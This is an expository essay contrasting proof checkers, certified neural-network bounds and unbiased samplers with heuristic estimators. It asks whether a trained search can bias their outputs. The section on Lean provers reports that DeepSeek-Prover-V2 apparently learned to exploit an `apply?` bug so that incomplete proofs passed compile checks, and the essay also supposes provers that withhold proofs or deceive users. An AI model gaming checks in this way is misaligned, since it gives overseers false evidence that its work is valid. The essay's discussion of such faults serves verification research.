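# Why a learned search can bias a heuristic estimate but not a checked proof

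## Proof checkers, heuristic estimators and the search for arguments

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical statement and a proposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator is a program, so far largely hypothetical, that reads the definition of a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Both programs rely on something else, such as a mathematician, a search algorithm or a trained AI model, to find the proofs or arguments, but they differ in how much their answers depend on that source.

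Mathematicians have used proof checkers for decades, but heuristic estimators are much newer. Christiano, Neyman and Xu defined them in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) and posed the problem of building a good one. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, and much of the later work on heuristic estimators also comes from ARC.

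### Checking a proof

In the notation of the 2022 paper, a proof checker is a function V(φ, π), where φ is a statement in a formal, machine-readable language and π is a candidate proof. V returns ⊤ if π proves φ, ⊥ if π disproves φ, and ? if π does neither. A ? gives no information about φ, because a faulty proof gets a ? whether φ is true or false. V keeps returning ? until it is given a valid proof or disproof.

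A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Soundness lets people accept a theorem without trusting its prover. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 two independent groups took one day to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude had written the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Nobody had to read all those lines, which would have been impossible in a day. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), people ran several different checking programs on the proof in case one had a bug.

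### Guessing without a proof

Many precisely stated questions have no known proof either way. The standard example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 70 million apart. Terence Tao and others reduced that bound to 246 the following year, and in September 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician and OpenAI researcher, announced a bound of 186, with an AI model supplying key steps. Su said in an interview with 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture was still far from solved.

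A sensible guess at the number of twin primes, by contrast, takes a few lines. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same holds for x + 2. The probability that both are prime is harder to find because it depends on how the two events relate. The presumption of independence treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation. For events this means multiplying the probabilities, P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B), and for quantities in general it means multiplying the averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is then about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N, a number that grows without limit as N grows. Applying the presumption again, across the different pairs, gives a probability of 1 that the conjecture is true.

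Some relations between x and x + 2 are easy to notice, and each one changes the estimate. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd as well. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random one, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Both x and x + 2 avoid being multiples of 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which happens in 1/3 of cases, compared with 4/9 if the two were independent. The estimate therefore falls by a quarter, to 1.5 times the original. The prime 5 lowers it by a further sixteenth, 7 by a thirty-sixth, and later primes by less and less. According to Christiano and colleagues, all known corrections together raise the original estimate by about 30%, to 2C₂N/ln²N, where C₂ = 0.660... is the twin prime constant. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large N. The conjecture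 agrees with the numerical data, and mathematicians expect a proof to be extremely difficult.

The same reasoning can be applied to pairs of primes (x, x + 1). If each number is prime with probability about 1/ln N and the two events are treated as independent, there should be about N/ln²N such pairs up to N and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so (2, 3) is the only such pair. Accounting for parity, which doubled the estimate for twin primes, therefore reduces this one to a single pair.

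The method assigned probability 1 to a false statement even though every step followed the rule, because the probability covered only chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, for instance, the method predicts about one twin prime pair, and finding none or several would not be surprising (there are four). The probability did not cover defeasibility, the possibility that a further valid argument revises the estimate. The number N/ln²N does not show whether an argument about parity has been left out.

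### From a habit to a program

Number theorists have reasoned like this for a long time, and Christiano and colleagues credit the principle to a 2012 blog post by Tao. Tao's "basic heuristic" is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. His "advanced heuristic" is that events with a known correlation, and no other suspected correlation, should behave as if they were independent after accounting for the known one. The parity correction in the twin prime estimate is an example of the advanced heuristic.

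Both rules leave a lot to judgement, starting with what counts as obvious. The older Cramér model treats the primes as a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. Its estimate for twin primes is roughly right but misses the 30% correction. The 2022 paper points out that if people could repair the model by proving any property they like about the primes and then treating the primes as a random set with that property, they could reach any conclusion. A working mathematician can tell a fair correction from a rigged one, and the paper asks whether a program could too.

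Such a program is a heuristic estimator, G(Y | π₁, ..., πₙ), where Y is a quantity with a formal definition, each π is a heuristic argument, and the output is a number. For a statement, Y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and G returns a probability. The 2022 paper wrote the estimator as an E with a tilde. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) changed the letter to G, for "guesser", to stress that the output is not an ordinary expected value.

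Unlike V, G cannot abstain, so it returns a default estimate before it receives any arguments. Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no square roots calculated, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the default estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 should move the estimate to 90.5, leaving the other nineteen digits at 4.5. G also takes a set of arguments rather than the single proof that V takes, because a heuristic argument does not settle a statement as a proof does. If Alice has a reason to think a statement is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, G must combine the two.

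For some narrow problems, a crude estimator is easy to write. One such problem is estimating the probability that a boolean circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. The circuit computes one output bit from several input bits through gates such as AND, OR and XOR. The simplest program calculates each gate's probability of outputting 1 from the probabilities of its inputs, treating those inputs as independent. On a three-input circuit in the 2022 paper, this gives 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, and the estimate is too high because two AND gates near the end share an input. Given an argument based on the shared input, an estimator should lower its estimate. ARC's best attempt at a program that accepts such arguments in general often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

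The paper asks six things of a good estimator:

- The estimate of a constant c is c, whatever the arguments.
- The estimate is linear: for the same arguments, G(aX + bY) equals a·G(X) + b·G(Y).
- It respects proofs: any proof of a bound on Y has a counterpart among the heuristic arguments that keeps the estimate within the bound, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An argument with no bearing on Y leaves the estimate of Y alone.
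- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- Unless the arguments give some reason to think X and Y related, G(XY) equals G(X) · G(Y).

Nobody has yet defined "no bearing on" or "some reason to think" precisely, so the items that use those phrases are informal. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and the 2024 paper still calls the estimator hypothetical.

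### Finding arguments and judging them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes heuristic estimation as a generalisation of proof checking. The comparison below comes from the 2024 paper and ARC's summary of it, *Research update*, except for the labels on the left, which are new.

| | Proof checking | Heuristic estimation |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A formal statement | A formal expression for a quantity |
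| What the search supplies | A purported proof | A list of heuristic arguments |
| Language of that input | A formal language for proofs | A formal language for heuristic arguments |
| The program that judges | A proof checker | A heuristic estimator |
| Output | Accept or reject | An estimate of the expression |
| Requirements on the program | Soundness and completeness | A list of desirable properties |

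The analogy is close in most rows of the table and weakest in the bottom one. Soundness and completeness (every provable statement has a proof that the checker accepts) are exact requirements, and there are good reasons to believe that existing proof checkers meet them. Heuristic estimators instead have a list of desired properties, some of them informal.

Three things in this table should be kept distinct. The quantity Y has one true value, fixed by its definition regardless of what anyone knows. The search procedure, which may be a person, an algorithm or a trained model, finds the arguments and may stop before it has found all the relevant ones. G is the program that turns those arguments into a number by rules fixed in advance. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that G does no searching and that its output "is only as sophisticated as the arguments that it has been given." In the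 twin prime case, number theorists did the searching by noticing the effects of parity, then of divisibility by 3, then by 5, and a formal G would only have done the arithmetic.

### Why anyone wants estimates

Heuristic estimates are still useful now that machines can prove famous theorems, partly because many true statements may have no proof of manageable length. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, so the count should be about 1,000, and they are quite confident that it lies between 500 and 2,000. Proving even this range may require checking numbers one by one, on a scale no computer could manage. A heuristic argument needs only the relations that someone has noticed and doesn't have to rule out all others, as a proof does.

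Running experiments, the other obvious alternative, fails for rare events. Consider whether the widely used function SHA-256, which scrambles its input into 256 bits, has a 256-bit input for which every output bit is 0. If the output bits behave independently, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. Since there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, that at least one works. Random trials would have no realistic prospect of finding it. Christiano and colleagues note that distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while a heuristic argument can often do so exponentially faster.

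The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in heuristic arguments because of neural networks. A developer may want to know how often a model would do something disastrous but too rare to turn up in tests. In 2024 ARC judged that formal proofs of tight bounds on the interesting behaviour of large networks were out of reach. It did not prove this, and automated provers have improved a great deal since, though a better prover is no help where no proof of feasible length exists. Heuristic arguments might be short even where proofs are long, because they do not have to rule out every coincidence. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, places them between formal verification, which requires certainty, and interpretability research, which looks for explanations that people can understand. A machine must be able to check a heuristic argument, even if no person can follow it.

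The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since narrowed its aim. Its *ARC progress update* (2025) sets the goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network outputs. ARC still has a larger ambition, which its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes as a plan to estimate the frequency of catastrophe and train a model until the estimate is acceptably small.

Much would then depend on one number and the arguments behind it. If no person has to understand those arguments, a machine would probably search for them, quite possibly a trained one, and it would stop at some point with relations still unnoticed. This would be harmless with a sound proof checker, since a missing proof only leaves V at "?". But an estimator that was never given the parity argument (one of x and x + 1 is always even) would follow all its rules and still report infinitely many prime pairs (x,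 x + 1). It is therefore unclear whether the program that judges the arguments can still protect the answer from the process that found them.

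## Systems in which a learned search affects only efficiency

A proof checker V is sound if, for every statement φ and every string of symbols π, φ is true whenever V accepts the pair (φ, π). This holds however π was found, so the search that supplies the proofs cannot make a sound checker accept a false statement. Some methods for bounding the output of a neural network have the same property, and some sampling methods have a weaker version of it. In all of these systems, a trained model can choose part of the calculation, and its choice affects speed or precision rather than validity.

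### Why the source of a proof does not matter

Suppose that a company trains a model to write proofs, gives it a statement φ and gets back a string that V accepts. Because soundness holds for every string, φ is true. This argument does not depend on how the string was produced, so it holds even if the model learned from faulty examples, found the proof by luck or is trying to deceive its users. It would also hold if the string had come from a random character generator.

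A checker's soundness guarantee has to cover every string, not just nearly every string, because a learned prover does not pick strings at random. A checker that wrongly accepts one string in a billion would do well on random strings. But training rewards a prover for strings that the checker accepts, and if φ is false, every accepted string is a mistake. A sound checker makes no such mistakes. If a checker does make them, a good enough search would find one, so being right about nearly all strings gives little protection against a prover trained on the checker's verdicts.

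The prover affects which theorems people obtain. With a weak prover, V returns "?" on statements that a better one would have proved, and an adversarial prover could withhold a proof it had found. In both cases the user can see that there is no result. But even an adversarial prover cannot supply an accepted disproof of a true statement φ. Such a disproof would be a proof of φ's negation, which is false, and soundness rules out an accepted proof of a false statement.

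V checks one string at a time, so later discoveries do not change whether it accepts π. No one can find a valid disproof either, because φ would then be both true and false. Someone who has one accepted proof therefore does not need to know which other arguments exist or when the search stopped. In contrast, a single argument about parity changed the heuristic estimate for prime pairs (x, x + 1) from infinitely many pairs to one.

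### Learned provers in Lean

Many learned provers now write proofs in Lean. A Lean proof usually consists of tactics, short commands such as "simplify this expression" or "search the library for a lemma that fits". Lean expands the tactics into a complete formal proof, and a smaller program called the kernel, which corresponds to V, checks the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the kernel as the only component that provides mathematical certainty. Everything else, including any trained model that picks the tactics, only produces candidates for the kernel to check.

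OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with results produced by an unreleased model, shows how much difference the kernel makes. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced that it was publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

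The kernel will reject a sign error that breaks an argument, provided that the formal proof follows the written one. Without a formal proof, readers must rely on their own checking or on the model's accuracy. The model's training then matters a great deal, because a model that makes more sign errors produces more false theorems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reported that he was concerned about the proofs that had no Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field and, according to Infobae, found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal verification.

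### A prover that exploited a fault in Lean

A proof checker can be sound as specified, but the software that implements it can have faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of Lean provers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found such a fault. DeepSeek trained these provers partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for proofs that pass a check.

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing step. A proof that contains it will compile, normally with a warning. The tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a lemma that fits, has the same effect as `sorry` if it remains in the finished proof. *LeanTree* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's published proofs of two problems from the Putnam mathematics competition used `apply?` and were therefore incorrect.

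The warning was missing because of a bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. They found the fault in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two of them by the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. That model had beaten the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems related to cardinal numbers, and *LeanTree* suggests that it may have done so by learning to exploit `apply?`, which the larger model had not learned to do.

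*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines another attempt by the smaller model, on a 1997 Putnam problem. The proof looked like an ordinary induction, but in the inductive step the model had written fallbacks that made Lean use `apply?` if the legitimate tactics failed. The proof compiled, and an automatic scan for the word `sorry` found nothing. The auditors then had Lean list the axioms the theorem depended on. The list included `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, which meant that part of the proof was missing.

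In these cases the evaluators checked only that the file compiled cleanly, which is a weaker test than the kernel's, and training rewarded the prover for passing it. The kernel itself had not accepted a false statement. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an interface that provers use to try out tactics. An older version of the interface did not run the kernel on the steps that tactics filled in, so it let some incorrect proofs through. *NanoProof* now rechecks every finished proof directly in Lean.

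If the checking software has a bug, the prover's training matters again. A model that tries millions of proofs and learns from each success is likely to find the apply? bug and use it repeatedly, even though a person writing proofs by hand might never come across it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. They recommend using patched versions of Lean, routinely listing axioms, and running the strictest available check both during training and at the end. Running several independent checkers also helps, because a string that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to work on the others.

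### What an accepted proof leaves open

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a formal statement follows from some axioms. If a file declares P as an axiom, anyone can prove P by citing it. Some axioms are easier to miss. For example, the tactic native_decide speeds up calculations by assuming that Lean's compiler works correctly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known faults in the compiled code have led to proofs of False, from which every statement follows.

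The formal statement may also fail to express what its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced a mechanical certificate of an error, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some of the errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change its meaning without any error message. In one problem the hypotheses contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could solve the problem without doing the intended mathematics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

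OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had a related weakness. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's paper did not match the Lean proof published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem stands, but the Lean proof does not verify the written argument, which is the part that people can learn from.

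The guarantee also disappears if people treat "?" as evidence. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and the results it published fall into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It could be sensible to guess that a conjecture is probably false because the model failed on it, but that guess depends on what the model is good at, how long it ran and whether its developers report the failures. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself. If so, the list of theorems reflects which questions the model tends to choose, even if every theorem on it is true.

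### Bounds that hold for every choice

Neural network verifiers use a learned search differently. A verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays above some threshold for every input in a region, for instance that no slight change to a photograph can alter the label a classifier gives it. Many networks alternate between linear steps and the function relu(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Linear steps are easy to bound, but the kink in relu makes the problem hard, so verifiers replace relu with straight lines that lie above or below it.

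For every slope a between 0 and 1, the line ax lies on or below relu(x). Where x is positive, relu(x) equals x, which is at least ax because a is at most 1. Where x is zero or negative, relu(x) equals 0, which is at least ax because ax is zero or negative. If the verifier needs a lower bound on relu(x) − 0.5x for x between −1 and 2, it can replace relu(x) with ax. This gives the line (a − 0.5)x, whose lowest value on that interval is at x = −1 or x = 2.

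| Slope a | Line below relu(x) − 0.5x | Lower bound on [−1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x | −1 (reached at x = 2) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 (everywhere) |
| 1 | 0.5x | −0.5 (reached at x = −1) |

The true minimum is 0, at x = 0. All three bounds are valid because the function never falls below any of them, and a slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum. The bound would hold whether a trained model chose a or it was picked at random.

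This works only because a stays between 0 and 1. With a = 1.2, the line rises above relu for positive x, and the same calculation would give a lower bound of −0.1 for relu(x) − 1.1x, which is false because the expression equals −0.2 at x = 2. The verifier's designer therefore has to find a range of choices for which the inequality always holds and confine the search to that range.

An earlier method, CROWN, set the slope to 1 if the interval extended at least as far above zero as below it, and to 0 otherwise. In the example above, this gives a slope of 1 and a bound of −0.5. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead gave every relu whose input could have either sign its own adjustable slope, and tuned the slopes by gradient descent, the technique used to train neural networks. They noted that the slopes "do not affect correctness of the bounds". Researchers now call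 this method α-CROWN, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts it with CROWN's fixed rule.

In a network with many layers, the argument runs by induction. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, set out the steps:

1. Assume that the verifier can already compute a valid lower bound on any weighted sum of one layer's outputs.
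2. Use such bounds to find an interval that contains the input of each relu in the next layer.
3. Choose a slope for each relu and replace the relus with lines that are valid on those intervals.
4. The result is a weighted sum of the earlier layer's outputs plus a constant, and the verifier already has a valid bound for that.

Each step is valid for every permitted set of slopes, so the final bound is too. The search for slopes can stop at any point or get stuck on a poor choice, and the resulting bound will still be valid, though perhaps loose. If the bound is above the threshold, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the verifier has to find better slopes or split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one.

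*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends the approach to functions other than ReLU, where the valid choices may be harder to describe in advance. The search proposes a slope, and the verifier shifts the line up or down until it lies entirely above or below the function on the interval. For an upper line with slope m, the required offset is the largest value of f(x) − mx on the interval. Calculating this exactly for every neuron at every step would be too slow, so the verifier encloses f between two curves made of straight segments and calculates a safe offset from those.

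Verifiers are software, and they have faults too. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of α-CROWN, won the 2025 edition of an annual competition for neural network verifiers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three other tools produced 62 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, 55 of them from a single tool. One benchmark used artificial networks with known answers so that the organisers could test whether the verifiers were correct. Rounding causes a subtler problem, because the proofs above assume exact arithmetic. The organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

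### Samples that are right on average

Random sampling can also make use of a learned component, though the guarantee is weaker. Suppose that someone wants to know how often a network produces a forbidden output on inputs from a distribution p, and that the true answer is one in a million. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, which ideally produces the forbidden output much more often. To correct for the change, it gives each input x the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the average over all samples, where an input that triggers the forbidden output counts as its weight and any other input counts as 0. Its expected value is

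Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x),

where both sums run over the inputs that trigger the forbidden output. The proposal cancels out, leaving the probability that the person wanted. This works for any proposal that covers the event, which means that q can produce every triggering input that p can.

A trained model might supply the proposal q, and a good proposal greatly reduces the number of samples needed. If half the samples from q trigger the forbidden output, in the same relative proportions as under p, each of those samples has a weight of 0.000002. An estimate from 1,000 samples then has a typical error of about 3%.

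With a poor proposal, the expected value is still right, but nearly every run gives the wrong answer. If q triggers the output only once in a million draws, as p does, then 99.9% of runs with 1,000 samples contain no hit and return an estimate of 0. The remaining 0.1% return at least 0.001, a thousand times too high. If q triggers it only once in a billion draws, a run has about a one-in-a-million chance of a hit, and a single hit gives an estimate of 1. The expected value is right only because these rare overestimates balance the zeros.

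A prover's failures are easier to notice than a sampler's, because V returns "?" when the prover fails. A sampler with a poor proposal returns 0, which looks like a valid estimate. Since all 1,000 samples have the same value, the usual standard error is also 0, so the estimate looks precise. If the proposal does not cover the event at all, the estimate's expected value is too low, and the samples contain no sign of the problem.

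*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) applies a related idea to measuring how well programs play poker, which is hard because luck affects the results so much. When the program Claudico played four professionals, it lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet after 80,000 hands over seven days the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. AIVAT reduces the effect of luck with a value function, which estimates how good each situation in the game is for a player. For every random event, it corrects the player's result by adding the average value of all the possible outcomes and subtracting the value of the actual one.

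Suppose a player is equally likely to get a good card or a bad card, and the value function rates them at +10 and −10. The average is 0, so AIVAT subtracts 10 from the result after a good card and adds 10 after a bad one. These corrections remove luck, and over many hands they average out to zero. If an absurd value function rates the good card at −100 and the bad card at +300, the average is 100, and the corrections are +200 and −200. These corrections add noise to the results, but they still average out to zero.

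AIVAT makes similar corrections for the decisions of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, and it averages over the private cards such a player might have held. Burch and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed value function. In their experiments, AIVAT with a good value function needed less than a tenth as many hands to reach a statistical conclusion.

### Choosing after the cards are dealt

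The proof for AIVAT assumes that nobody picks the value function to suit the hands under evaluation. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately broke this assumption, using 10,000 hands from an experiment with the poker program Pluribus. They let the value function take any value in every situation in the data and tuned those values on the same hands they were evaluating.

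They first minimised the variance of the results, an objective earlier researchers had proposed for training value functions. After 250 steps of gradient descent, all fourteen players appeared to be winning more than two big blinds per hand, with small standard errors. (The big blind is a forced bet used as poker's unit of account.) Poker players consider a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate. The result was also impossible, because in poker one player's gain is another's loss.

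Kim and Sandholm then tuned the value function to make particular players look like winners or losers. They used the t-statistic, a player's average result divided by its standard error, which usually counts as significant above about 2 or below about −2. Ten steps of gradient descent or ascent produced overwhelming evidence both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. For Pluribus, the t-statistics were about 93 and −95.

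Any of these value functions would have been harmless if Kim and Sandholm had chosen it before the cards were dealt, because each function's corrections average to zero over all possible deals. For the actual deal, the corrections can add up to almost anything, and a search that sees the cards can pick a value function whose corrections all have the same sign. In the earlier example, someone who knows that the player got the good card can rate it at −100 and the bad card at +100, which adds 100 to the player's result.

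An unbiased sampler is right only on average over random draws, and the search must make its choice before those draws to preserve that guarantee. Kim and Sandholm therefore advise evaluators to fix the value function before they see the evaluation data. Similarly, someone who tries twenty importance sampling proposals and reports only the lowest estimate has a biased estimate. Proof checkers and certified bounds do not need this precaution, because every accepted proof is valid and every permitted slope gives a valid bound, however closely the search examined the statement or the network before choosing.

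### What the guarantees cost

A proof checker gives no answer until someone finds a proof. Better provers find proofs sooner, and formalising a proof has become much quicker. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. But a sound checker might return "?" indefinitely where tight proofs are out of reach, as the Alignment Research Center judged them to be for the interesting behaviour of large neural networks.

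A certified bound can always be computed, but it may be too loose to use. α-CROWN encloses the possible inputs of each layer in a box, with one interval for each relu. If the true region is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or 100 times as far in 10,000 dimensions. The bound therefore has to allow for combinations of values that can never occur. Chiu and colleagues show that the best slopes already give the exact minimum over the box at each layer, so the remaining looseness comes from the box, and better slopes cannot remove it.

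Tighter descriptions of the region take more computation. Chiu and colleagues describe the tightest family, based on semidefinite programming, as too computationally demanding for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, whereas the looser methods scale to millions. Their own method is a compromise between the two. They measured verified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier can prove that small changes won't alter the classifier's correct label. On five image classifiers, their method raised it by between 17% and 57.5% compared with earlier methods. The classifiers were the same throughout, so the earlier methods failed on those images because of loose bounds, not any weakness in the networks.

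Unbiased sampling increases variance, and some of that increase can be avoided by weakening the guarantee. Kim and Sandholm cut the number of poker hands needed by up to 43% by giving less weight to uncertain estimates, but this can introduce bias. The problem is much worse for rare events. Without a useful proposal, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once, and about three trillion for a one-in-a-trillion event. A learned proposal could reduce these numbers to a few thousand, but only if its training had already found the kinds of input that cause the event. If a disaster has never occurred in testing, there may be no examples to train the proposal on.

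## How an estimate depends on which arguments were found

A heuristic estimator G must always return an estimate, so wherever it lacks an argument it uses a default assumption, usually that two quantities are unrelated. If the search misses an argument that relates them, G still treats them as unrelated, which affects the estimate. By contrast, a missed proof only leaves a proof checker's verdict at "?".

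ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme case. A network takes n-bit strings as input, and G has only an uninformative argument that puts the network's average output at 0. G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1, but ARC thinks G's estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. The 100 results fix only 100 terms of the average, and the other terms keep their default value of 0 because no argument connects them to those results.

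If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, but G cannot return 1 until the search finds it. ARC accepts this limitation because it wants estimates that follow from a network's structure, and it expects them to beat sampling once the structure is known. Until then, G could be wrong by almost the full range of possible values, while sampling 100 random inputs would give roughly the right answer even if nobody understood the network.

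### A circuit with a shared input

For the three-input circuit in the 2022 paper, the crude estimate was 30/64 and the true value was 16/64. The following circuit has the same crude estimate and true value. Its inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

- s = XOR(z₁, z₃), which is 1 when z₁ and z₃ differ
- u = OR(z₁, z₂) and v = OR(z₂, z₃)
- output = XOR(AND(s, u), AND(s, v))

The probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2 for s, 3/4 for u and for v, and 3/8 for each AND gate. The error arises at the last gate, where the calculation treats the two AND gates as independent even though both depend on s. The table shows how the estimate changes as a search finds the relevant relations one at a time.

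| Relation added | Calculation | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 | 30/64 | +14/64 |
| Both AND gates use s | 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) | 12/64 | −4/64 |
| u and v both use z₂ | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 8/64 | −8/64 |
| When s is 1, z₁ and z₃ differ | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 | 16/64 | 0 |

The output can be 1 only if s is 1, which happens half the time. In that case, the output is 1 if u and v differ. Treating u and v as independent gives a 3/8 chance that they differ, but they share the input z₂. If z₂ is 1, both are 1. If z₂ is 0, they equal z₁ and z₃, which differ half the time under the default assumption. The last relation corrects this assumption, because z₁ and z₃ always differ when s is 1.

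All three relations are true, but adding the second changes G's estimate from 12/64 to 8/64 and doubles the size of the error. A search that stopped there would leave G with a worse estimate than it had before.

### Choosing which covariances to track

An appendix to the 2022 paper describes a family of estimators in which an argument is a list of quantities to track. The estimators work on arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply real numbers, with independent inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest estimator, mean propagation, tracks only the mean at each gate and multiplies means at each multiplication gate. For an input z, it estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, although the true mean is 1.

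Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], so an estimator that has the covariance can compute the average of a product exactly. But a circuit with n gates has roughly n²/2 pairs, and tracking them all is slow when n is large. Sparse covariance propagation tracks only the pairs listed in its arguments. If it is given several arguments, it combines their lists. When a calculation needs the covariance of an unlisted pair, the estimator uses 0.

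Take the circuit that computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). Its average output is 1, which comes entirely from the z₂ × z₂ term. To find this, the estimator needs a chain of three covariances:

1. z₂ with itself
2. z₂ with 1 + z₂
3. 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂

If the list includes all three pairs, the estimate is 1. If any pair is missing, a zero in the chain makes the estimate 0, the same as with no list. The estimate therefore stays at 0 while the search adds the first two pairs, and someone watching it might wrongly conclude that it had settled.

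A default of 0 for a missing covariance can also contradict the covariances on the list. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list includes a covariance of 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z, but omits X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z). With the default of 0 this is −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative. Given the two known covariances, the missing one must lie between 0.62 and 1.

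Christiano and colleagues think 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is probably the right guess for the missing covariance, which would make the average 0.42. They reject the easy fix of rounding negative answers up to 0, because it amounts to assuming that the unknown terms exactly cancel the known ones. They also believe this failure is closely connected to the impossible probabilities their method gives for boolean circuits. The estimator can avoid the problem for covariances by tracking every pair, but they know of no fix for relations among larger groups of variables that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

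ARC's newer estimators also discard information when they simplify intermediate results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes them as alternating between "deduction" steps, which do part of the calculation exactly, and "projection" steps, which simplify the result to keep it from becoming unmanageably complex.

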